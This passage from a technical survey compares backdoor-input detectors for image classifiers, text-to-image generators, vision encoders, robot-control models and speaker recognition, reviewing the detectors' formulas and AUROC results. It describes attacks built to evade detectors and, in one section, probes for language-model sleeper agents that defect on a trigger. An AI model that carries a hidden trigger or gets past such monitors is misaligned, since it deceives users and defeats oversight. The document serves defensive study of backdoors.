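$$\text{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\{C(n\cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

Here $C(x)$ is the model's label for image $x$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of factors by which SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel value, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The term in the sum is 1 if the scaled image gets the same label as the original and 0 if it doesn't. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and SCALE-UP sets any result above 1 to 1.

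Suppose a classifier labels any photograph "bird" if it has a white square in the corner, and it is given a photograph of a truck with that square. The square is already at the maximum brightness of 1, so multiplication leaves it unchanged. The area around it rises from a brightness of 0.05 to only 0.55 at the largest factor, so the square stays visible. The truck washes out, but the classifier still labels all 5 copies "bird", so the SPC is 1.

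A photograph of a ship without the square keeps the label "ship" when its pixel values are multiplied by 3 and by 5. At 7, 9 and 11, so much of the picture turns white that the model gives other labels. The label stays the same in 2 of 5 copies, so the ship's SPC is 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the truck but not the ship.

Guo and colleagues checked that the difference comes from the backdoor and not from the mark alone. As they increased the pixel values, confidence in the original label fell for both marked and unmarked images in a model without a backdoor. In backdoored models, it fell for benign images but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones.

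They also prove that a triggered image keeps the target label when its pixel values are multiplied, but the proof covers only a simplified kind of model, in the limit where the training set contains as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Real attacks poison far fewer examples, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems caused by the upper limit on brightness. First, multiplication can erase a white trigger by turning its surroundings white. If the corner behind the truck's square had a brightness of 0.15, it would reach 0.45 and 0.75 at the first two factors and pure white at the third. If the label then changed, the truck would keep "bird" in only 2 of 5 copies, which would tie it with the benign ship. Second, multiplication hardly changes benign images that are almost entirely black and white, such as a photograph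 of a printed page, so they keep their labels and look suspicious.

When Hou and colleagues tested SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, its AUROC against the *BadNets* patch was still 0.962, so erasure can't have been a serious problem there. But false alarms were a serious problem. Across eight attacks, SCALE-UP flagged 19 to 29 per cent of benign images from outside the target class and 54 to 94 per cent of those from the target class.

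### Comparing different kinds of damage

STRIP and SCALE-UP flag inputs whose predictions are unusually stable, while TeCo flags inputs whose predictions are much more stable under some kinds of image corruption than under others. Liu and colleagues noticed that a backdoored model is about equally robust to most kinds of corruption when the image is benign. When the image is triggered, the model may keep predicting the attacker's label under one kind of corruption at full strength but stop predicting it under a slight amount of another, depending on how each affects the trigger.

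TeCo applies 15 common types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. For each type, it records the lowest level that changes the model's label, or 6 if none does. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of the recorded values.

Suppose, for example, that five types of corruption change a benign photograph's label at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.63. A photograph with the white square gives 6, 6, 1, 6 and 1, because two of the corruptions disable the square at level 1 and the other three never do. Its average is 4, close to the benign photograph's, but its standard deviation is 2.45. The fixed threshold of 1 that Liu and colleagues tried would separate the two.

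TeCo can detect a trigger whatever it looks like, even a robust one, as long as some corruptions disable it at much lower severity than others. This takes more computing time, because one image can require up to 75 extra predictions. Using fewer severity levels reduces that number, and Liu and colleagues found only a modest loss of accuracy in most settings.

The TeCo evaluation covered seven attacks on ten combinations of dataset and network, except for one attack on the largest dataset that required too much computation. TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943, and its standard deviation across attacks averaged 0.036.

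The two older detectors in the comparison varied much more. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, STRIP's AUROC averaged 0.584 and FreqDetector's averaged 0.888. FreqDetector looks for unnatural frequency patterns in the image and doesn't use the model. Against a warping trigger, however, its AUROC ranged from 0.426 to 0.655 across the ten combinations, while TeCo's ranged from 0.888 to 0.987.

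### Warped and sample-specific triggers

Three papers tested the same warping attack, WaNet, on CIFAR-10 with networks of the same general family, so their results can be compared. All three also tested an invisible sample-specific attack, and two tested an "input-aware" attack, whose pattern also depends on the image. A dash means the paper does not report that combination.

| Trigger | Detector | AUROC in Guo and colleagues | AUROC in Liu and colleagues | AUROC in Hou and colleagues |
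|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | STRIP | 0.989 | 0.790 | 0.931 |
| | SCALE-UP | 0.971 | – | 0.962 |
| | TeCo | – | 0.911 | 0.998 |
| Blended | STRIP | – | 0.726 | 0.453 |
| | SCALE-UP | – | – | 0.644 |
| | TeCo | – | 0.935 | 0.675 |
| Warped | STRIP | 0.475 | 0.395 | 0.469 |
| | SCALE-UP | 0.925 | – | 0.672 |
| | TeCo | – | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| Invisible, sample-specific | STRIP | 0.498 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
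| | SCALE-UP | 0.945 | – | 0.942 |
| | TeCo | – | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Input-aware | STRIP | – | 0.283 | 0.962 |
| | SCALE-UP | – | – | 0.967 |
| | TeCo | – | 0.905 | 0.909 |

All three papers find that STRIP performs at or below chance against the warped trigger and the invisible sample-specific one, probably because STRIP overlays a second picture on the input. A warp only moves edges already in the picture, and the unwarped overlay obscures that movement. A sample-specific pattern is made for one picture, and blending changes that picture. In both cases the overlay disables the trigger along with the rest of the image, so the model's predictions become at least as uncertain as they do for a benign image.

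SCALE-UP multiplies pixel values, which changes the picture and the pattern together and leaves warped edges in place until the detail around them turns white. This would explain why SCALE-UP detects both triggers better than STRIP does, and perhaps also why its results for warping are so uneven.

The papers disagree about how well the same detector works against the same type of attack. STRIP's AUROC against the input-aware attack is 0.283 in one paper and 0.962 in another. When Hou and colleagues repeated earlier tests, TeCo's AUROC against blended triggers fell from 0.935 to 0.675, and SCALE-UP's against warping fell from 0.925 to 0.672. A tendency for researchers to get better results from their own detectors doesn't explain every difference, because TeCo did better against patches in Hou and colleagues' tests than in its designers'. How each backdoored model was trained evidently matters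 a lot. In Hou and colleagues' tests, SCALE-UP's AUROC against the input-aware attack was 0.967 on CIFAR-10 but 0.322 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

These results don't show that warped or sample-specific triggers escape detection in general. Some perturbations destroy these triggers and others leave them intact, but a defender who doesn't know which trigger she faces still has to choose a perturbation.

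### Disturbing the model instead of the image

Hou and colleagues avoid the limit on pixel values by leaving the image alone and changing the model's parameters. Their detector, IBD-PSC, uses batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that puts the signals passing through a layer on a common scale and then adjusts them with two learned numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$b = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

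Here $a$ is the signal, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. IBD-PSC multiplies $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by 1.5, starting with the last such layer and working backwards. It keeps adding layers until the altered network misclassifies more than 60 per cent of a small clean set, in their tests 100 images. If this takes $k$ layers, the detector makes $n = 5$ altered networks, with $k$ to $k+4$ layers amplified. The score is the average confidence that these networks still have in the label $y'$ that the original network gave:

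$$\text{PSC}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k}^{k+n-1} \hat F_i(x)_{y'}$$

where $\hat F_i$ is the network with its last $i$ batch-normalisation layers amplified. Benign images lose their labels because the defender has chosen a level of distortion at which most clean images do. Triggered images mostly keep theirs, and the detector flags an image if the average confidence is above 0.9.

IBD-PSC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 0.983 and 1.000 across the attacks in the table, including 0.998 for the blended trigger and 0.984 for the warped one. On the ImageNet subset, its lowest AUROC against seven attacks was 0.967. Hou and colleagues, who designed IBD-PSC, reported that these were the best results for pixel-level triggers among the methods they compared. The detector requires access to the weights, a network with batch normalisation, and a trigger whose effect persists under amplification.

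The explanation is less settled than the results. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that enough amplification makes the network assign every image to the attacker's target class. Triggered images are already assigned to that class, so their classification doesn't change. By the same argument, benign images of the target class should also keep their classification and cause false alarms, but only 0.2 per cent of them did with the *BadNets* patch. Hou and colleagues found that amplification tends to move these images to classes that are harder for the network to learn. They did not expect this and do not explain it.

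The expected problem did appear with the warped trigger, where IBD-PSC flagged 69 per cent of benign images from the target class and 8 per cent of those from other classes. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the overall false positive rate was about 14 per cent, despite the AUROC of 0.984.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, apply the same approach to models that generate pictures from written prompts. The trigger is then in the text and there are no input pixels to disturb. Their detector, SET, changes the model's cross-attention, the mechanism through which each region of the emerging picture draws on the words of the prompt. If $S$ holds the scores that say how relevant each word is to each region, and $V$ the content that the words contribute, the scaled response is

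$$R^{\lambda} = \text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

The softmax function turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and a larger $\lambda$ concentrates the attention on the words with the highest scores. If two words have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets 55 per cent of the attention at $\lambda = 0.2$, 73 per cent at the normal setting of $\lambda = 1$, and 99.9 per cent at $\lambda = 7$.

SET sets $\lambda$ to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. For each value, it measures the response offset in several layers over the first five steps of image generation. The offset is the mean squared difference between $R^{\lambda}$ and the normal response. A small neural network trained on 1,000 benign prompts then compresses these offsets into a point, and the suspicion score is the point's squared distance from the benign centre.

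Detecting triggered prompts by distance doesn't require knowing in which direction they will differ. This matters because Li and colleagues found that some backdoors make the response more sensitive to scaling and others make it less sensitive. SET therefore relies on a weaker assumption than dominance, namely that the backdoor changes how the response reacts to scaling in some consistent way. Their theorem adds little support. It assumes that benign and triggered prompts differ in sensitivity, which is most of what needs to be established, and shows that their average curves then separate. It also applies only to values of $\lambda$ close to 1.

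SET's AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 against three attacks with fairly conspicuous text triggers. It was 0.929 when the trigger was a sentence structure and 0.834 when it was a phrase such as "beautiful cat". One older detector scored 0.998 against one of the conspicuous triggers but 0.055 against the sentence structure. Despite its much higher AUROC on the sentence-structure attack, SET classified only 65 per cent of those prompts correctly because its threshold was poor. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

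### Hiding the image piece by piece

If a trigger dominates, removing it should cause a sudden change. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for this change in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other models to use. The paper suggests that a trigger takes almost all of the encoder's attention until enough of the trigger is removed, and that attention then returns to the ordinary content of the image.

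BackdoorIDS divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid and masks the 256 squares one at a time in random order. It uses the first three quarters of this sequence, because near the end even a benign image has lost so much that its embedding jumps. The first five embeddings set the scale. The detector computes the average cosine distance between them, $\tilde P$, where the cosine distance between embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$ is

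$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

It then multiplies $\tilde P$ by a constant and uses the result as the radius for a clustering method that links nearby points. If the embeddings fall into more than one cluster, it flags the image.

When a photograph contains the white square, masking a few pieces of the beach hardly moves the embedding, so the radius is small. When a mask covers the square, the embedding moves much further than the radius and a second cluster forms. In an unmarked photograph, each mask moves the embedding a little, so the radius is larger and the whole sequence forms one cluster. The defender needs no clean samples, because the test compares each image with masked versions of itself.

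Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS against patch and blended triggers on five combinations of attack and encoder. It caught 83 to 97 per cent of triggered images, but also flagged 17 to 28 per cent of clean ones. Their main results don't include AUROC, so the method is hard to rank against the others.

In the one test with reported counts, 5 per cent of the images were triggered, and 523 of the 2,661 alarms were correct, or about one in five. The main results base the radius on only the first five embeddings. This is an odd choice, because using more reportedly brought false alarms close to zero and still caught more triggered images than rival methods.

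Many of the missed images were harmless. In the same test, the backdoor worked on 90 per cent of the triggered images that BackdoorIDS caught but only 49 per cent of those it missed. Image quality could be a bigger problem in practice. With one encoder, detection failed completely once JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100.

A model that answers questions about pictures takes two inputs, so a test can keep the image fixed and change the question, as *Trap on Text* (2026) does. This kind of test works only if the trigger in the image influences the answer across different questions. That is plausible for a white square that forces a fixed reply, but less plausible for the advertising backdoor in *Hidden Ads*, which activates only when the user asks for a recommendation.

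### Attackers who know the test

Dominance results from how attackers usually train backdoored models, so an attacker who knows about the detector might train one differently. Several of the papers tested this. Guo and colleagues found that a backdoor designed to evade SCALE-UP reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.467. But adding a little random noise to the image greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate, so a defender could respond that way.

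Liu and colleagues report a similar trade-off for TeCo, but their figures support it only in part. With a patch trigger, the attacker lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.576, but this also reduced the model's clean accuracy from 92 to 51 per cent, and a user who tested the model would reject it. With the invisible sample-specific trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while clean accuracy fell only from 93 to 90 per cent and the attack success rate from 97 to 92 per cent, losses that most attackers would accept. On two other datasets, the same approach left TeCo's AUROC at about 0.91.

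IBD-PSC held up best in its designers' tests, with an AUROC of at least 0.93 in every case except, again, the warped trigger, where it scored 0.819. Hou and colleagues attribute this resistance to the detector choosing which layers to amplify after the model arrives, so an attacker can't easily predict them.

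## What do a model's internal activations reveal?

Most perturbation tests are based on a backdoored model's answers. A defender with access to the model's activations may find that they differ between two inputs even when the answers agree. Suppose a classifier labels two photographs "bird", one of a bird and the other of a truck with the white square in the corner. The network relied on feathers for the first label and on the square for the second, so the activations in its intermediate layers probably differ.

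The latent separability assumption generalises this idea. A layer that outputs 512 numbers maps each input to a point in a 512-dimensional space. The assumption is that triggered and benign inputs occupy different regions of that space even when the model gives them the same label. The comparison is restricted to one label because inputs with different labels, such as birds and trucks, occupy different regions anyway.

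Attackers who know how a detector works can often weaken this separation. Even without such an attacker, a detector that reads activations can't separate triggered inputs from benign ones any better than the best possible detector that reads the inputs, because the model computes its activations from those inputs.

The assumption doesn't specify which layers differ or what the difference looks like. Each detector has to add a guess of its own.

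### Abnormally large activations

Wang and colleagues treat a backdoor as a kind of overfitting. A small trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image, so training tends to give it very large activations and leave the model unusually confident in the target label. Their detector, MMDF, caps every activation in a copy of the network and compares the copy with the original.

The clipped copy replaces the activations $h_l$ of layer $l$ with $\min\{h_l, z_l\}$, where $z_l$ holds the ceilings. The defender chooses ceilings that keep the copy's outputs close to the original's on clean images. At the same time, she generates artificial images that make the copy as confident as possible in each class, and lowers the ceilings to limit that confidence.

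The suspicion score is the amount of confidence that clipping removes. Let $f_c(x)$ be the original network's raw score for class $c$, $\bar f_c(x)$ the clipped copy's score, and $c^*$ the label that the original network gives. Then

$$S(x) = \Big[f_{c^*}(x) - \max_{k\neq c^*} f_k(x)\Big] - \Big[\bar f_{c^*}(x) - \max_{k\neq c^*}\bar f_k(x)\Big]$$

Each bracket is the margin between the score of the label $c^*$ and the highest score of any other label. Suppose the original network gives the marked truck a score of 20 for "bird" and 6 for the runner-up, and clipping reduces the 20 to 7 and leaves the 6 unchanged. The margin falls from 14 to 1, so $S = 13$. For a real bird, the scores might be 11 and 5 before clipping and 10.5 and 5 after, so $S = 0.5$.

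Wang and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images for each of six attacks. Clean and triggered scores separated clearly for the two attacks that paste a visible 3 × 3 patch onto the image, but overlapped for the other four. Wang and colleagues conclude from the ROC curves that the score is effective against all six.

Another result shows how much the overlap matters at a fixed threshold. The system keeps an image's original label unless MMDF flags the image, in which case it rules that label out. A triggered image that activates the backdoor therefore gets the target label only if MMDF misses it. The remaining attack success rate is an upper limit on the share of triggered images that activate the backdoor and escape detection.

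| Trigger | Scores of clean and triggered images | ASR without defence | ASR with MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | clearly separated | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Patch, with correctly labelled training images | clearly separated | 94.1% | 0.01% |
| Blended patch | overlap | 95.1% | 1.2% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | overlap | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| Warped | overlap | 96.3% | 2.7% |
| Input-aware | overlap | 94.3% | 3.4% |

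MMDF missed few working triggers, but it again raised more false alarms than its threshold was meant to allow. With the warped trigger, the drop in clean accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of at least 3.9 per cent, if the figures with and without the defence describe the same networks.

The method is weakest when a trigger barely raises the activations. Wang and colleagues found that the chessboard pattern raises them only slightly above their clean levels. With MMDF running, that attack succeeded 18 per cent of the time on average across five networks on a dataset of traffic signs. The standard deviation was 31 percentage points, so the detector must have worked well on some of the networks and badly on at least one.

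Large margins are also less likely when the payload doesn't contradict the image. For example, the backdoor that adds an advertising slogan to a correct answer doesn't have to outweigh a true label.

### The path through the layers

A detector called TED ("topological evolution dynamics") checks which clean examples an input resembles at each layer, and it doesn't require large activations. The marked truck should resemble other trucks in the early layers and birds only later, as the network forms its prediction. A real bird should resemble other birds throughout. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and extends it.

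The defender needs a few clean examples of each class, which together form the set $\mathcal{V}$. At layer $\ell$, she sorts them by the distance between their activations and those of the incoming image. Let $v_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th nearest example, $y(v)$ the true label of an example, and $c$ the label that the model gives the incoming image. The image's rank at that layer is

$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = c\}$$

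A rank of 1 means the nearest clean example has the predicted label. With 50 clean examples and four layers, a real bird might have ranks of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the marked truck 12, 21, 9 and 1. Both have a rank of 1 at the last layer, so a detector that checked only that layer would not distinguish them.

TED then compares the whole sequence of ranks, $R(x)$, with those of the clean examples. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which the clean sequences vary most. If the columns of $U_K$ are those directions, the suspicion score is the part of the sequence that they can't reproduce:

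$$e(x) = \lVert R(x) - U_K U_K^{\top} R(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Ranks show which example is nearest, but not how near it is. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a triggered image can lie far from every clean example and still have a bird as its nearest neighbour. The image then gets a rank of 1 even though it doesn't resemble any bird. This happens more often when the defender has few clean examples.

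TED++ therefore adds a distance limit, $\tau_\ell$, at each layer. With five clean examples per class, it takes the three in each class that are nearest to the incoming image and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The limit is the largest such distance over all classes. If the image is further than $\tau_\ell$ from every clean example of its predicted class, TED++ replaces the image's rank with the worst possible one, $|\mathcal{V}|$. If the limit is 4 and the truck is 9 away from the nearest bird, the truck's rank at that layer changes from 1 to 50.

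Le and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with five clean examples per class. They also tested IBD-PSC, the perturbation method that amplifies layers of the network. A class-specific trigger works only on images from certain classes.

| Trigger | AUROC of IBD-PSC | AUROC of TED | AUROC of TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Blended | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Warped | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
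| Trojan | 0.965 | 0.629 | 0.942 |
| Input-aware | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Patch, designed to weaken separability | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.996 |
| Blended, designed to weaken separability | 0.859 | 0.623 | 0.931 |
| Class-specific | 0.834 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| Class-specific and input-dependent | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.888 | 0.830 | 0.967 |

TED++ has its clearest advantage on class-specific triggers. These triggers work only on images from certain classes, so they don't dominate the prediction, which is the signal that perturbation tests mainly rely on. STRIP and SCALE-UP scored between 0.46 and 0.60 on them. TED++ can still detect that an image's middle-layer activations don't resemble those of its predicted class.

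TED++ needs little clean data. With 20 clean examples per class, its average AUROC was 0.992, compared with 0.870 for TED. With only two per class, TED++'s average fell to 0.946 and TED's to 0.692. TED++'s average fell more, from 0.967 to 0.880, when the clean set lacked four of the ten classes.

How much the activations of triggered and clean inputs overlap depends on the layer. Le and colleagues traced images with the Trojan trigger through a network and found that their activations at first lay among those of clean images, separated from them in later layers, and mixed with them again near the end.

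Earlier research designed two attacks to show that latent separability can fail. Le and colleagues dispute this research, arguing that most layers still separate triggered images from clean ones because TED++ scores 0.996 and 0.931 against those attacks. These scores show that the two attacks left a detectable difference, but not that every attack must leave one. TED, which examines the same layers, scored only 0.623 against one of these attacks, so a particular statistic can miss a difference that exists.

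With five clean examples per class, TED++ exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 in only 11 of 22 combinations of attack and dataset. The paper's summary, which describes AUROCs above 0.95 in almost all cases, is therefore too generous.

TED++ was probably tested on only 50 triggered and 50 benign images per attack on CIFAR-10, since its published AUROC and F1 scores fit a test of that size. The standard error of an AUROC near 0.93 would then be about 0.03, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. With 50 images of each kind, the F1 score of 0.952 on the class-specific trigger implies that TED++ caught all 50 triggered images but also flagged five benign ones, a false positive rate of 10 per cent despite a perfect AUROC.

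### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models designed to behave well until a trigger in the prompt makes them defect. Depending on the model, defecting meant writing code with security holes or insulting the user. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) reports that very simple detectors predicted defection with AUROCs above 0.99.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a summary of the same work, the company calls these detectors "defection probes". Each one is a linear classifier on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that every layer of the model reads and adds to. In the simplest case, the score of a prompt $x$ is

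$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x), \qquad w = h(\text{"yes"}) - h(\text{"no"})$$

where $h$ stands for the activations and $w$ is a fixed direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model two versions of a short exchange in which a user asks whether it is doing something dangerous. The model's reply is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other, and the probe uses the difference between the resulting activations. The two versions mention neither the trigger nor the payload, so a defender could write them without knowing either.

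The same generic pairs worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and for both payloads. Anthropic's explanation is that a prominent direction in a sleeper agent's activations represents whether the model is about to defect, and a linear classifier can easily pick out that direction.

This result is promising for triggers made of ordinary content, because the probe responds to what the model is about to do rather than how the input looks. A prompt on a normal topic could still get a high score. But the probe can only help if the model represents the payload as something like danger, which seems plausible for deliberately insecure code and less plausible for a cheerful slogan after a correct answer.

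If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 83 per cent of triggered prompts at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

Anthropic also cautions that its researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, and leaves open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without such training. According to the forum post *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a later paper claims that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.) This limits what the probes show about deceptive models in general, but it has little bearing on backdoors, which somebody always plants. For backdoors, it matters more whether the probes also work on models other people trained, with other payloads.

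### Words that stand out in a picture generator

A backdoor in an image generator may change only one object, the style, or a small area of the picture, while the rest of the prompt still determines everything else. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector, NaviT2I, that doesn't require the trigger to dominate the output. It measures how strongly each word affects the generator's activations.

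NaviT2I replaces one piece of the prompt at a time with padding, skipping common words such as "a" and "on". If $p$ is the prompt and $p_k$ the prompt without its $k$-th piece, the change in a typical layer $\ell$ is

$$\delta^{(\ell)}(p, p_k) = \frac{1}{N_\ell d_\ell}\,\big\lVert A^{(\ell)}(p) - A^{(\ell)}(p_k)\big\rVert_1$$

where $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of the layer's activations and $N_\ell d_\ell$ is the number of entries in it. This is the average absolute change per activation. NaviT2I adds up the changes over the layers and flags a prompt if one of its words has an unusually large total. If six words in a prompt had totals between 1.0 and 1.4 and a seventh had 4.0, the seventh would stand out.

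Zhai and colleagues examined four backdoored generators, using a coarser measure of activation and 500 prompts at each step. In all four, trigger words changed the activations more than ordinary words did. Removing an ordinary word from a triggered prompt made almost no difference in two of the generators, as the dominance assumption predicts. It did make a difference in the other two, where the gap between trigger words and ordinary words was also smaller. Detectors based on dominance had trouble only with those two generators.

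These generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps, often 50. NaviT2I runs only the first step. To check that early steps matter most, Zhai and colleagues switched between a triggered and a benign prompt partway through. The picture followed whichever prompt came first, even when the other prompt was used for more steps.

They also prove that the difference a prompt makes to one step is at most of the order of

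$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the amount of noise left and $\alpha$ measures how far the picture is from settling which prompt produced it. The exponential term is 0.61 when $\sigma_t^2 = 1$ and 0.007 when $\sigma_t^2 = 0.1$, so a prompt can have little influence once most of the noise has gone. This explains why NaviT2I can ignore later steps, but not why trigger words should stand out from others in the first one. The evidence for that is experimental.

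Zhai and colleagues report an average AUROC 20 per cent higher than the best earlier method's, and NaviT2I takes 7 to 14 per cent of the time needed to generate a picture. But comparing words could be harder when the trigger is an ordinary word such as "dog", because removing it from a prompt changes the picture a good deal in a clean generator too.

### Robots that meet a trigger

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into the robot's next movements. A backdoor can make the robot fail the task or do a different one, even though each movement may look reasonable on its own.

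TrustVLA, the defence by Fu and colleagues, looks for a loss of contrast between different parts of the scene. It takes the activations for each piece of the image at each layer and converts them into scores for the $V$ tokens in the model's vocabulary. If $e_k$ is the exponential of the score for token $k$, the uncertainty for that piece of the image is

$$\text{EU} = \frac{V}{S+V}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{V}(e_k + 1)$$

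A larger total $S$ means less uncertainty. In normal operation, EU varies across the scene. In the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues examined, the trigger made EU nearly uniform in the late layers and unusually variable in the early ones. TrustVLA combines these signs with the amount of evidence in $S$ into a suspicion score.

TrustVLA uses only activations to raise the alarm, then uses the model's attention weights to suggest where the trigger might be. It masks each candidate region and checks whether the suspicion score returns to normal, which is a perturbation test. Finally, it paints over the region so that the robot can continue.

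In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for one attack and all 2,000 for another, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either. Fu and colleagues do not claim the same for semantic triggers. If a trigger can't be separated from an object the robot needs, they want the system to stop safely instead of painting over the trigger.

*TMT* (2026) tests TrustVLA on other attacks and proposes a detector with two parts, both of which use internal representations. One part examines the tokens that enter the main body of the model, before its layers have processed them. If $X$ holds $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each, and $m$ is the average of the tokens from the robot's previous decision, the score is

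$$s_M = \frac{\lVert X + f_\theta(X, 0; m)\rVert_F^2}{Nd}$$

The designers train the network $f_\theta$ on benign runs only. Its ideal output here is $-X$, which would give every input a score of zero. The test works because the network makes larger errors on scenes unlike those in its training data. The test checks only whether the scene looks unusual, not what the robot's model does with it.

The other part checks how the model processes the tokens. A second network, $g_\phi$, learns to predict the change from one layer to the next in benign runs:

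$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $H_\ell$ holds the activations at layer $\ell$, and $\sigma_\ell$ puts the layers on a common scale. The suspicion score is the average squared error over the worst-predicted tokens. TMT raises an alarm if either part crosses its threshold.

The designers trained each detector on benign runs of three tasks and tested it on others. The table includes STRIP, adapted for robots.

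| Trigger | Detector | AUROC | Triggered runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | STRIP | 0.770 | 22.6% | 0% |
| | TrustVLA | 1.000 | 100% | 0.6% |
| | TMT | 1.000 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Physical box in the scene | STRIP | 0.940 | 4.0% | 0% |
| | TrustVLA | 0.268 | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| | TMT | 0.983 | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| Red dot plus the word "carefully" | STRIP | 0.749 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
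| | TrustVLA | 0.475 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| | TMT | 1.000 | 73.6% | 0% |

TrustVLA detected the white patch perfectly but did worse than chance on the box. Its AUROC on the box was still only 0.325 even after training on every task, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain the failure. The loss of contrast that Fu and colleagues found may occur in some attacks but not others. TMT's designers ran this comparison themselves, though, and describe it as post hoc, so an independent test would be more convincing.

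STRIP and TMT had high AUROCs, but their thresholds were poorly placed, so STRIP caught very few of the runs with the box and TMT missed more than a quarter of those with the red dot.

TMT's two checks are useful in different situations. On familiar tasks, the check on incoming tokens caught 95.4 per cent of the runs with the box. On new tasks it caught only 0.6 per cent, while the check on layer changes caught 83.4 per cent. In a plot of the incoming tokens, triggered and benign ones overlap.

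However, TMT chooses which layer change to monitor only after it has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task and confirmed it statistically. The results on new tasks therefore apply only after an earlier incident and don't show how well TMT would catch an attacker's first attempt.

*TMT* also reports a test on a real robot arm, with 30 runs for each of two new tasks. TMT caught every triggered run with no false alarms. RND, a general anomaly detector, did the same, although the version adapted for this test used only the robot's physical state and not the model's activations. The backdoor sent the arm towards the wrong object, which was apparently easy to detect from the arm's movements.

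In the demonstration of this attack, the trigger was an aubergine, and the robot picked up a knife instead of a carrot. An aubergine is an ordinary object near a robot that handles vegetables. But *TMT* defines benign runs as those without the trigger, so a detector could have separated benign runs from triggered ones by reacting to the aubergine itself. Running a clean model with an aubergine on the table would show whether the alarm depends on the backdoor.

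## How do detectors score on semantic triggers?

The robot with the aubergine is an unusual example, because researchers have mostly measured AUROC against artificial patterns. Some collections of backdoored models include no semantic triggers, and Berta and colleagues mention one where most of the models have patch triggers instead. This makes it hard to check the common claim that detectors drop to roughly chance when the trigger is meaningful content.

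Existing results don't support the claim in that general form. Some detectors drop to chance on semantic triggers, but others lose only a few hundredths of AUROC, and a few do better than they did against a patch. The evidence is also less direct than it looks, because in many of these tests someone edited the meaningful content into the input or placed it in front of a camera, whereas the dog in our example was already in the user's photograph.

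### Speech with an emotional tone of voice

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors against seven backdoors in a model that identifies which of 251 people is speaking. One trigger was a steady beep added to the recording, and another was emotional speech, which the paper classes as semantic. STRIP's AUROC was 0.9997 for the beep and 0.766 for emotional speech, which is much lower but still well above chance.

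Wang and colleagues' own detector, also called STEP, fell only from 0.9997 to 0.977. It needs only the model's labels and runs two tests on each recording. First, it mixes the recording with other people's speech, as STRIP does, and treats the label as suspicious if it stays the same. Second, it applies 11 mild distortions that shouldn't affect who seems to be speaking, such as background noise or a small change of speed, and treats the label as suspicious if it changes. STEP learns what is normal for each test from benign recordings and then combines the two scores.

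The table gives AUROCs for four of the seven triggers. The everyday-sound trigger is a clip of environmental noise, and the room-echo trigger makes the recording sound as if it were made in a particular room.

| Detector | Beep | Everyday sound | Emotional speech | Room echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.762 |
| STEP, mixing only | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.566 | 0.581 |
| STEP, distortions only | 0.895 | – | 0.944 | 0.940 |
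| STEP, both | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
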